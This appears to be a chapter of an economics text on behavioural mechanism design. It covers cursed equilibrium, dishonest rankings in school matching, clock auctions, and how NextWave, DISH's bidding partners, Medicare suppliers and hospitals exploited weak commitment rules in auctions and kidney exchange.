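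Ada overbids for the painting and Cora for the oil field because neither asks what would have to be true for her bid to matter. Voters can make the same mistake. In a 2014 experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa, a subject and two computers voted on whether a hidden ball was red or blue. The computers always voted red when the ball was red and sometimes when it was blue, so they could disagree only if it was blue. The subject's vote was pivotal, meaning that it decided the result, only when the computers disagreed, so voting blue was always best. Most subjects missed this when everyone voted at once, but many more got it right when they saw the computers' votes first.

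Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin developed a theory of this kind of neglect in 2005. In a cursed equilibrium, each player correctly predicts how often rivals take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the rivals know. She chooses her best reply by putting weight χ on the belief that rivals' actions don't depend on their information and weight 1 − χ on the belief that rivals follow their actual strategies. The result is an ordinary equilibrium when χ is 0, and the player is called fully cursed when χ is 1.

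Suppose Ben owns a company whose value to him is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. He knows the value. Ada doesn't, but she knows the company would be worth 50% more to her than to him. She makes one offer, and Ben accepts if it covers his value. If she offers 60, he sells only when the company is worth less than 60 to him. On average, it is then worth 30 to him and 45 to her, so she loses 15. Whatever she offers, she gets on average three quarters of what she pays, so her best offer is zero.

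A fully cursed Ada thinks that the company is worth an average of 75 to her whether or not Ben accepts. She therefore maximises

(75 − b) × b/100,

and offers 37.5. With χ at one half, she would offer 30.

When Samuelson and Bazerman ran this experiment, most offers were between 50 and 75, so even full cursedness explains only part of the error. The theory also can't explain why Ada overbids for the painting. With private values, rivals' information doesn't affect what the painting is worth to her, so cursed equilibrium predicts honest bidding.

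### Four explanations for dishonest rankings

Researchers also disagree about why people misreport their preferences under deferred acceptance. Suppose school A is worth 100 to Ada and school B is worth 60. She has a one-in-ten chance of getting into A, and B is certain to admit her if A does not. She should list A first, but she lists B first.

She may misunderstand the rule and think that listing A first puts her place at B at risk, as it would under immediate acceptance. If so, a better explanation or a simpler rule should help, and people who understand the rule should rank honestly.

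She may instead distrust the organisers. Li points out that distrust can be justified, since the American residency match used to tell students that honest ranking was in their interest when its algorithm did not guarantee this. But in experiments summarised by Hermstrüwer (2019), in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, subjects ranked honestly more often after correct advice and less often after wrong advice, so they seem too trusting if anything. In Hermstrüwer's own experiment, about 30 per cent of matchings were stable after students received an explanation of deferred acceptance, and 100 per cent were stable when students were simply told that strategic ranking never helps. Israel's psychology applicants received similar advice and many still made errors, so distrust may matter more outside the laboratory.

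Bnaya Dreyfuss, Ori Heffetz and Rabin suggest that applicants may fear disappointment. Listing A first gives Ada an average value of 64, compared with a certain 60 if she lists only B, but it also raises her hopes. Nine times in ten she gets B and falls short of her expectations by 0.1 × 40 = 4. One time in ten she gets A and exceeds them by 0.9 × 40 = 36. Weighted by their chances, the bad and good surprises each average 3.6. If a disappointment counts three times as much as an equal pleasant surprise, the two together lower the value of the honest list by 7.2, to 56.8. Ada then does better by leaving A off her list and taking the certain 60.

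Ada may also care about where she ranked the school she gets. Meisner (2021), in *Report-Dependent Utility and Strategy-Proofness*, studies applicants who enjoy getting the school they put first or dislike being turned down by it. If getting her first-listed school is worth an extra 5 to Ada, listing B first gives her 65 and the honest list gives her 64.5. Even a very weak feeling of this kind can make listing B first better for her if her chance at A is small.

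All of these explanations fit the finding that people with poor chances made more errors, both in Hungary and among American medical students. The two emotional explanations imply different choices if A is certain to reject Ada. Fear of disappointment gives her no reason to leave A out, because she has no hope of getting in, but a desire to get her first-listed school still leads her to put B first.

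Meisner notes that able people misreport even when the stakes are high, which is hard to explain as misunderstanding. But medical students who did worse on a reasoning test misreported more often when ranking imaginary hospitals for gift cards. This suggests misunderstanding, since few people would feel hurt by rejection from an imaginary hospital.

### Taking turns instead of writing lists

If case-by-case reasoning is the obstacle, rules that don't require it should produce more honest play. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if the worst result of honest play is at least as good as the best result of deviating. Li (2017) proved in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that people can recognise their best strategy under such a rule even if they can't reason case by case.

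Li replicated the difference between clock and sealed auctions, and also had groups of four subjects divide four prizes. In one version, subjects submitted rankings and a computer gave each person in turn the highest-ranked prize left on their list. In the other, they took turns picking from the remaining prizes. Honest play leads to the same result in both, but groups reached it in 93 per cent of games when they took turns and 64 per cent when they submitted lists. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the most common error on the lists was swapping the two best prizes.

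Fear of disappointment could also explain this result, because someone who picks from the remaining prizes knows what she will get. Obviously strategy-proof games are also not always easy to play. For example, when White can force a win from a chess position, the winning strategy meets the definition, but strong players often miss it because it requires planning many moves ahead.

### Which part of the clock helps?

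A clock auction differs from a sealed one in several ways, and only one of them makes it obviously strategy-proof. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated these differences by adding intermediate formats to Li's design. In one, subjects submitted sealed bids, then watched the price rise on a clock as each bidder was dropped at the price they had bid. In another, subjects bid live on the clock but couldn't see how many rivals remained.

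After the first three rounds, bids were closer to values in the ordinary clock auction than in the plain sealed one. Watching the clock after bidding accounted for about half of this improvement. Bidding live, the step that makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, accounted for only 12 per cent of it, which was not statistically significant. Seeing how many rivals remained accounted for almost 40 per cent, although this information should make no difference when values are private.

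Obviousness may still matter for people who take part only once. In the first round, subjects who bid live came much closer to their values than those who submitted sealed bids. By the second round, those who had watched the clock had caught up. Subjects in the plain sealed auction went from bidding too little to bidding too much, and eventually about 40 per cent of bids exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1. In every other format, that share stayed below 20 per cent.

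Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people discover a dominant strategy from feedback rather than by looking for one. Zhang suggests that the clock also breaks the problem into easy comparisons. At a price of 11, Ada only has to ask whether she would want the painting for 11, which is simpler than comparing a bid of 10 with every other possible bid. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this explanation from learning.

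Feffer and Tokarski (2026), in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, interpret the result as people applying their understanding of a familiar auction to an unfamiliar one. But although subjects knew from the instructions that a clock would follow their sealed bids, their first bids were no better than in the plain auction, which suggests they needed to see the clock run.

### Deferred acceptance step by step

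Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no stable matching rule can be made obviously strategy-proof for every set of school priorities. Researchers have therefore tested versions of deferred acceptance that meet a weaker standard of simplicity, in which students apply to one college at a time and learn the result before choosing the next. Honest play is an equilibrium in these versions but not a dominant strategy, because other students could in principle react to what they have seen.

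Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov found in 2020 that more students played honestly in the step-by-step version than when they submitted lists, and that more of the matchings were stable. Hermstrüwer cites two less encouraging experiments. In one, subjects skipped partners they wanted, and fewer than half of the markets reached a stable matching. In the other, the step-by-step version did only slightly better than lists.

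Zhang reports that Bó and Hakimov later tested a similar approach on other rules, including top trading cycles, which in effect lets students swap their priorities at different schools. When students picked one school at a time, honest play rose from 35 to 55 per cent in one setting and from 56 to 67 per cent in another.

They also tested a rule like Li's, in which people choose in order of priority. The rate of honest play was 72 per cent when subjects submitted lists and 75 per cent when they made tentative picks, which is not a significant difference. It rose to 98 per cent in an obviously strategy-proof version. Yet subjects got no better prizes in that version than with tentative picks, so most of the errors it prevented must have been harmless.

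More steps also give people more chances to make mistakes. Zhang describes an obviously strategy-proof procedure for sharing out a good, in which participants repeatedly choose whether to stop or move by one more unit. It produced the intended division no more often than asking people how much they wanted, apparently because small mistakes accumulated.

### Five descriptions of one rule

Changing what people know about a rule is easier than changing the rule. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 542 people, 287 at Cornell University and 255 online. Each person competed with three computerised players for four prizes over ten paid rounds of deferred acceptance. The rule was always the same, but each participant first received one of five descriptions of it, with matching training. None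 of the descriptions advised people how to rank the prizes.

The traditional description taught the algorithm step by step. A second description also explained the full calculation, but in terms of a menu. The other players' rankings and the priorities determine which prizes a participant can get, and she receives the one she ranked highest. A third description gave only this two-step outline, without saying how the computer worked out the menu. With this outline, one sentence can explain why a participant should be honest: her ranking can't change her menu, and an honest ranking gets her the best prize on it.

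A fourth group learned a plain-language version of the textbook definition of strategy-proofness. The fifth was told only that the computer would try to take their rankings into account.

After the ten rounds, everyone answered 18 questions about strategy-proofness. One was whether people who want to earn as much as possible must sometimes rank their most valuable prize second or lower.

| Description | Score on strategy-proofness | Honest rankings |
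|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Traditional account of the algorithm | 56% | 56% |
| Full algorithm in terms of a menu | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition | 62% | 53% |
| Menu outline only | 71% | 59% |

People who learned the traditional account knew hardly more about the algorithm's main strategic property than people who had learned almost nothing. Inattention alone does not explain this, because 76 per cent of them worked out the algorithm's result by hand without a mistake at the first attempt in their last training task.

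The menu outline clearly improved understanding, but its effect on behaviour is less certain. Honest ranking was 11 percentage points more common with the menu outline than with almost no information, but it was also 8 points more common with the traditional account, which barely improved understanding.

Understanding and honesty were closely related among individuals. People who scored below about 75 per cent on the questions ranked honestly about half the time, with little difference between lower and higher scorers. Above that level, most groups ranked honestly 80 to 100 per cent of the time. This favours misunderstanding as the main explanation for misreporting, at least for small cash prizes. If the main cause were fear of disappointment or pride in getting a first choice, many people who understood the rule would still have misreported. However, people who understand such rules may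 also differ in other ways, and rejection by a real school probably hurts more than missing out on a small prize.

### Honest by default

Nearly half of the rankings were honest even in the group that had learned almost nothing, so an honest list doesn't prove that the participant understood the rule. Guillen and Veszteg (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, tested this with a reversed version of deferred acceptance. Each student applies first to the school at the bottom of her list and then moves up, so the best strategy is to list the schools from worst to best. The instructions were nearly identical to those for the standard version, with "highest" replaced by "lowest".

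In an experiment at Waseda University in Tokyo, 68 per cent of students played the dominant strategy under the ordinary rule. Under the reversed rule, only 16 per cent did, and 31 per cent still listed the schools from best to worst. Guillen and Veszteg conclude that roughly half of the honest ranking in such experiments comes from people following a default without understanding the game. The reversed rule is so odd that it may have confused some students who understood the ordinary one, but about the same number of students solved a practice example under each rule.

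Honesty can also be more common under a rule that doesn't guarantee that it is the best strategy. Under deferred acceptance, a student whose application eventually fails can still keep others from getting their first choices, as Cora did with Ada and Ben in the earlier example. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which Onur Kesten proposed in 2010, lets such a student waive her priority at a school when that priority can't help her, but it is not strategy-proof.

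Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2022), in *School Choice with Consent*, nevertheless found more honest ranking under this rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, give the rates as 65 to 70 per cent under the adjusted rule and 45 to 55 per cent under the ordinary one. Students who stood to gain most from the adjusted rule were more likely to rank honestly. The rule's complexity may be another reason, because people who can't see how to manipulate it may simply rank honestly.

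Hoshino and colleagues tested the same two rules and three others with large language models as the applicants. In each market, five models applied for five places and were given everyone's preferences. They ranked honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments, under both ordinary and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. But they did not always rank honestly more often under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which is not. The models' training data may also have included the fact that honest ranking is the best strategy under deferred acceptance, so their honesty is no better evidence of strategic reasoning than that of the students in Tokyo.

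## What happens when players can default, withhold or act outside the rules?

In real auctions, a winner may fail to pay or a supplier may refuse the contract it has won, whereas in a laboratory the winner pays and the experimenter hands over the prize. A hospital may also keep the patients who are easiest to match out of a matching system.

### NextWave and the option to walk away

In its C-block auction of 1996, the FCC offered smaller companies discounts and let winners pay over ten years. According to the law firm WilmerHale, these terms led many companies to bid highly inflated amounts. NextWave won the most licences, bidding about $4.7 billion for 63, including those from a follow-up sale. Later auctions of similar spectrum brought much lower prices, and NextWave couldn't raise the money it still owed. It had paid $499 million when it filed for bankruptcy in 1998, according to a U.S.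 House of Representatives document.

Easy payment terms favour bidders who are willing to default. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either 150 or 50, with equal probability, and the winner pays a tenth of the price now and the rest later. Ben always pays his debts, so he stops bidding at 100, the average value. Ada will pay the rest only if the licence turns out to be worth 150. If she wins at 120, she gains 30 half the time and loses her deposit of 12 the other half, so she gains 9 on average. She can bid up to about 136 before she expects to lose money. She therefore outbids Ben, though the licence is worth no more to her than to him.

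The FCC seized NextWave's licences and resold them in January 2001 for more than $16 billion. NextWave sued, and the Supreme Court ruled eight to one in its favour, leaving it free to use or sell the licences, as Urgent Communications' *Court backs NextWave over FCC* reported. The auction had assumed that the seller could enforce a winning bid, but the FCC could not enforce NextWave's in bankruptcy.

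### Two small companies with DISH's money

The FCC later stopped offering instalments but kept the discounts. In the AWS-3 auction, which ran from November 2014 to January 2015, a company with annual revenue below $15 million could get 25 per cent off. SNR Wireless and Northstar Wireless, formed 14 and 8 days before the application deadline, won 702 of the 1,611 licences sold. They bid $13.3 billion and claimed $3.3 billion in discounts.

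Nearly all the money came from DISH, a satellite television company with annual revenue of about $13 billion. DISH owned 85 per cent of each of the two companies and managed almost every part of their businesses. Judge Pillard (2017) describes the contracts in *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*. Each company owed DISH billions of dollars, due within seven years, and had little chance of building a network and earning that much in time. Its only realistic way out was to sell itself to DISH during a single 30-day period after five years, when a small company could first sell to a large one without paying a penalty to the FCC.

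### Three bids on one licence

DISH itself also entered the auction, and the three companies had agreed to coordinate their bids. They often bid the same amount on the same licence in the same round.

Suppose Ada's company and two partners each bid $100 million for the North licence. The computer picks one of them as the standing high bidder. The three bids add up to $300 million, but the group can owe only $100 million. All three companies have met the activity rule, so each keeps its right to bid on other licences later. A single company would have to bid on three such licences to keep as much eligibility, and might have to buy all three. The FCC hid bidders' names during the auction, so rivals couldn't tell that the three bids came from one group.

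AT&T complained that Dish Network's bidding group had made nearly 4,000 double and triple bids, and that these got around the activity rules and masked real demand (Meyer (2015), *AT&T targets Dish Network's Auction 97 bidding actions*). AT&T also said that in one round the group had close to $30 billion in bids but could have owed only a third of that (Fierce Network, *AT&T slams Dish's AWS-3 auction bidding strategy*). The research firm TMF Associates found that in New York, all three companies in the group bid on every paired licence they weren't already holding until round 15. SNR outbid itself in round 17.

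Verizon said that DISH left abruptly once prices reached a certain level, leaving only the two companies with discounts. It thought the bidding might have deterred competition, and its finance chief said Verizon had stopped bidding on some licences when they became too expensive (Meyer (2015), in *Verizon chimes in with questions about Dish Network's bidding activity*).

DISH replied that it had disclosed the agreements beforehand and that the rules allowed them. It pointed out that Verizon had used a similar arrangement with a small company in 2005, as Eggerton reports in *Dish Makes Case for AWS-3 Bids*. The FCC agreed that the companies had disclosed their ties, and found that no other bidder had proved that it was harmed.

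### Did the discounts cost taxpayers money?

Peter Cramton, who had studied the code bids of the 1990s, defended the discounts. In *Bidding and Prices in the AWS-3 Auction*, Cramton and Sujarittanonta (2015) argue that critics wrongly assume DISH would have bought the same licences at the same prices without a discount. The discount made DISH's partners bid more, which forced AT&T and Verizon to pay more. Prices for the main licences were about three times what investment banks had expected. On this view, the other bidders bore the cost of the discounts and taxpayers gained.

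Whether a discount raises revenue depends on who wins. Suppose a licence is worth 75 to Ben, who gets 25 per cent off, so he can bid up to 100. If it is worth 120 to Ada, who gets no discount, she wins either way, but Ben's discount raises the price she pays from 75 to 100. If it is worth 90 to her, she would win at 75 without Ben's discount. With it, Ben wins at 90 and pays 67.5, so the seller earns less and the licence goes to the bidder who values it less.

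Cramton and Sujarittanonta's argument is plausible for the licences AT&T and Verizon won, but it depends on DISH's spending being sensitive enough to price, which they assume rather than estimate. They also treat the three DISH companies as one bidder, so they don't address the complaint about double and triple bids. Higher revenue wouldn't show that those bids were harmless, since misleading rivals about demand can also raise prices. The Competitive Carriers Association, which represents smaller mobile companies, paid for the study.

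### Control, then default

In August 2015 the FCC ruled that DISH controlled both SNR and Northstar, which made them too large to qualify for any discount. One piece of evidence came from round 238, when SNR withdrew a bid it had held since round 77 and had to pay $11 million. Northstar then took the same licence for $11 million less. The group as a whole lost nothing, but SNR's other owners did, so the withdrawal would have made little sense if the two companies were independent.

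After the FCC denied discounts to Northstar and SNR, two DISH-backed bidders in its AWS-3 spectrum auction, it let them keep their licences at full price. They paid for about 500 and defaulted on 197, including New York and Chicago licences for which they had bid as much as $1.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2025). The defaulted bids totalled $3.4 billion, about as much as the discounts they had lost. The Benton Institute's *When is a Defaulter Not Really a Defaulter?* doubts that DISH, then worth over $27 billion, was unable to raise the money.

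The penalty was much tougher than in NextWave's day. The FCC's *Notice of Interim Default Payment Obligation for Auction 97 Licenses* (2015) explains that a defaulter owes any shortfall when the licence sells again, plus 15 per cent of the old or new winning bid, whichever is lower. In the earlier example, Ada could no longer leave the seller with the loss if the licence turned out to be worth only 50. But the FCC let bidders choose which licences to give up, and said the default would not bar SNR or its investors from future auctions. RCR Wireless reported that T-Mobile asked the FCC to make DISH and its partners pay 50 per cent more upfront next time.

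The companies went to court over the discounts. Judge Pillard's 2017 opinion upheld the finding of control, but held that the FCC hadn't given the companies clear notice that they would get no chance to change their contracts. The FCC warned of "moral hazard", meaning that bidders would have little reason to follow the rules if they could renegotiate after being caught. The companies revised their contracts, and the FCC refused the discounts again. Judge Millett's 2022 appeals court opinion upheld that refusal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

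### What the default cost

The 197 licences went back on sale in June 2026, in Auction 113. Days before bidding opened, the FCC settled with EchoStar, which now owns DISH. Under the FCC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), EchoStar would pay $3.437 billion minus the resale price and minus the $516 million that DISH had paid in 2015. If the licences had resold for $2.5 billion, EchoStar would have owed another $421 million. If the result was negative, it would get nothing back.

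Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar Agrees to Drop Suit over AWS-3 Auction* (2026) calls the settlement effectively the same as the existing arrangement. But the 2015 formula looks stricter. Applied to the totals in the same example, it gives about $1.3 billion (a shortfall of $937 million plus 15 per cent of $2.5 billion), while the settlement comes to $937 million, including what DISH had already paid.

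The licences sold for enough to clear the remaining debt, as the FCC (2026) confirmed in July. Some prices had fallen. The top bid for a New York licence was $974 million, according to Inside Towers' *AWS-3 Auction Concludes with All 200 Licenses Sold*.

The settlement formula includes no interest. At 3 per cent a year, $3.44 billion paid in 2015 would have grown to about $4.7 billion by the resale. The government got $516 million in 2015, which would have grown to about $0.7 billion at the same rate, and at most $3.57 billion from the resale, the total raised by Auction 113. By this rough calculation it lost at least $400 million, and the spectrum lay unused for more than a decade. DISH was responsible for only part of the delay, because Congress had let the FCC's authority to hold auctions lapse.

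The settlement may leave one claim open, because it doesn't cover lawsuits for defrauding the government, and a whistleblower had brought one over the discounts. Communications Daily's *VTel Fighting DOJ Move to Dismiss AWS-3 Auction Fraud Litigation* (2024) reported that the Justice Department had asked the court to dismiss that lawsuit.

The activity rule treats each registered bidder as a separate player, but in this case three bidders acted as one. The auction design also relied on winners paying for everything they won, and they did not. The FCC has since capped the discounts and banned most joint bidding agreements.

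### Medicare's auction for medical equipment

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays for equipment such as oxygen machines and wheelchairs. It used to pay fixed fees that were often far above market prices. In 2003 Congress required Medicare to use competitive bidding instead, but in 2008 it cancelled the first round of contracts after two weeks. A second round took effect in nine areas in January 2011, and competitive bidding expanded to 100 more in 2013.

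Suppliers submitted sealed bids, and the agency accepted the lowest ones until it had enough capacity. It then offered every winner the median of the winning bids, so up to half of them had asked for more than they were offered. Winners could refuse the contract at no cost once they knew the price.

Suppose five companies bid for three contracts of equal size.

| Bidder | Cost of supplying one machine |
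|---|---|
| Ada | 60 |
| Ben | 70 |
| Cora | 80 |
| Dan | 90 |
| Eve | 100 on average |

If all five bid their costs, Ada, Ben and Cora win and the price is 70. Cora would lose 10 on each machine, so she refuses to supply, and Medicare is one supplier short. If the lowest rejected bid set the price instead, all three would receive 90 and be willing to supply. Honest bidding would also be a dominant strategy, for the same reason as in a second-price auction.

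Suppose Eve is still negotiating with a manufacturer, and her cost is equally likely to be 50 or 150. An honest bid of 100 would lose. If she bids 1, she wins along with Ada and Ben, and the median sets the price at 60. She accepts the contract if her cost is 50 and refuses it if her cost is 150, so she gains 5 on average. If bids were binding, she would lose 40 on average. Her low bid also pushes the price below Ben's cost, so he refuses the contract.

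If Dan copies Eve and bids 1, two of the three winning bids are 1, so the price is also 1, and nobody will supply at that price. It is even an equilibrium for all five companies to bid 1, because no company can raise the price by changing its own bid and none has to honour its bid.

Brian Merlob, Charles Plott and Yuanjun Zhang tested Medicare's auction rules in a laboratory at Caltech and published the results in 2012. When the lowest rejected bid set the price and winners had to supply, prices were close to the competitive level and the lowest-cost bidders usually won. Under Medicare's rules, subjects bid very low, many winners backed out, and demand went unmet.

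### The economists' protest and the agency's reply

In September 2010, 167 economists and other auction experts wrote to Congress to criticise the design. In June 2011, 244 wrote to President Obama. Cramton was one of the organisers. They objected to the median price, the non-binding bids and the way the agency combined bids on many products into one score, which let companies bid low on some items and high on others that the score underweighted. They also complained that the agency had too much unexplained discretion over who won.

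The agency replied that it asked suppliers who bid unusually low for evidence that they could deliver at that price, and that more than nine in ten suppliers accepted their contracts. It reported savings of about $202 million in the first year and said its monitoring had found no harm to patients' access. The critics answered that spending also falls when patients don't get their equipment.

Later research partly supports the agency. Hui Ding, Mark Duggan and Amanda Starc found that prices for the breathing machines used for sleep apnoea fell by about 45 per cent, while the number supplied fell by only about 4 per cent. The drop in supply was concentrated among patients with less medical need. The old fees were probably so generous that even a badly chosen price left many suppliers with a profit. The laboratory auctions, which had no screening of bids and no suppliers with an existing business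 to protect, correctly showed what the rules rewarded but were a poor guide to how much harm would follow.

A 2015 law nonetheless required bidders to post a bond for each area. The agency set the bond at $50,000, and a company forfeits it if it refuses a contract after bidding at or below the median. In 2018 the agency decided to pay all winners the highest winning bid. In the example, honest bids would now set the price at 80. Cora would at least break even at that price, but she could do better by bidding just under 90.

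Companies submitted bids under the new rules in 2019. The following year, the agency awarded contracts for only two of the fifteen product categories, back braces and knee braces, because the other bids would not have produced the expected savings. Suppliers may have bid higher because they now had to honor their bids, which would suggest that some of the earlier prices were too low to last. They may also have hoped to set a high price for everyone.

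The brace contracts expired at the end of 2023, and the programme has no contracts in force in 2026. In 2025 the agency prepared rules for another round, with contracts due to start by January 2028. It proposed paying the 75th percentile of the winning bids, so some winners would again receive less than they asked for. However, the bond discourages them from bidding low and then refusing the contract.

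The median auction did not bind bidders to their bids or guarantee winners a price at least as high as they had asked for.

### Kidney exchange: donors who can't be bound

In kidney exchange, the law rules out both prices and penalties. Many patients have a relative who would give them a kidney but whose blood type or tissue doesn't match. Two such pairs can swap, with each donor giving to the other's relative, and longer cycles work the same way. A chain starts with a donor who has no particular patient in mind. The first patient's relative then gives to a second patient, and so on.

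American law forbids paying for organs, and nobody can force a donor to go through with an operation. Hospitals therefore usually carry out all the operations in a kidney exchange cycle at the same time. Otherwise, a donor could back out after his wife had received a kidney, and the pair that gave it would get none in return. A chain can proceed in stages because each patient receives a kidney before their relative gives one. If a donor drops out, the next pair misses that transplant but can still take part in another exchange.

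Few donors drop out of kidney exchange chains. Cowan and colleagues reviewed 1,748 transplants arranged between 2008 and 2016 by the National Kidney Registry, the largest American exchange, and found 20 broken chains. Only six broke because a donor chose not to continue. A model in which donors care only about their own relative would predict far more dropouts.

### Why hospitals keep their easy pairs

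Hospitals are a bigger problem for kidney exchanges than donors are. Suppose Ada and Ben are patients at one hospital, and Cora and Dan at another. Each has a willing but incompatible donor. Ada can swap donors with Ben or Cora, and Ben can swap with Ada or Dan. No other swap is possible.

If both hospitals enter all their pairs in a national pool, the pool can match Ada with Cora and Ben with Dan, and all four patients get a kidney. If the first hospital instead arranges a swap between its own patients, Ada and Ben, it still gets two transplants, but Cora and Dan get none. The first hospital therefore has no reason to use the pool, which charges fees and requires more paperwork. It may even lose a transplant by using it. If Dan weren't in the pool, only one swap would be possible, and the pool might match Ada with Cora and leave Ben waiting.

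Hospitals tend to match their easy patient-donor pairs internally and send the hard ones to the shared kidney exchange pool. A patient is hard to match if their blood contains antibodies against most donors' tissue, and few swaps are possible in a pool full of such patients. Like the early offers that broke up the market for young doctors, each private deal leaves fewer possible matches for everyone else.

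*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019), by Nikhil Agarwal, Itai Ashlagi and colleagues, found that most American exchange transplants involved only one hospital each, and that most hospitals were too small to match their patients efficiently. It estimated that fixing these problems could increase the number of exchange transplants by 30 to 63 per cent. The range partly reflects uncertainty about which pairs hospitals withhold from exchanges, and the estimate rests on simulations based on one exchange's data.

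"Market Failure in Kidney Exchange" identifies two reasons that exchanges arrange fewer transplants than they could. Hospitals bear the costs of using an exchange but receive only part of the benefit, much of which goes to patients and to the insurers who no longer have to pay for dialysis. Exchanges also fail to reward hospitals according to how many transplants their submissions make possible. A hospital that submits an easily matched patient and donor gets one transplant for its patient, although the pair may make several others possible.

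Agarwal and colleagues propose a points system. A hospital would earn points according to how many extra transplants each pair or donor it submits makes possible, and spend them when its patients receive kidneys. Submitting an easy pair would then help the hospital's harder cases. The system resembles VCG pricing, with points instead of money, because each hospital's reward depends on its effect on everyone else. They also recommend that insurers cover the costs of exchange, or that the government require hospitals to take part.

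The National Kidney Registry has since adopted a score that gives hospitals credit for what they add to the pool. It also issues vouchers, which let someone donate now in return for priority for a relative who may need a kidney years later. Because the donor has already given a kidney, the relative has to rely on the exchange to honor the voucher. Participation is voluntary, and hospitals can still arrange swaps among their own patients.

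The matching algorithm was designed for a pool that included every pair. But hospitals first chose which pairs to submit, and the algorithm could find the best set of swaps only among those.

### Attracting players and holding them to their word

In all three cases, the rules for choosing winners mattered less than the terms on which people could enter and leave. These terms are as much a part of the design as the pricing rule, because they determine which bids or pairs are submitted and what a bid means.

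Strict terms keep people out, so designers can't make every commitment as strict as possible. The FCC let NextWave pay in instalments and gave SNR and Northstar discounts because Congress wanted small companies to take part, and they rarely have billions of dollars in cash. Medicare's $50,000 bond is trivial for a national supplier but may deter a local one. A kidney exchange that punished hospitals for withholding pairs might lose those hospitals, so the points scheme rewards them for joining. Designers therefore need to analyse the size of a deposit or reward in the same way as the price.
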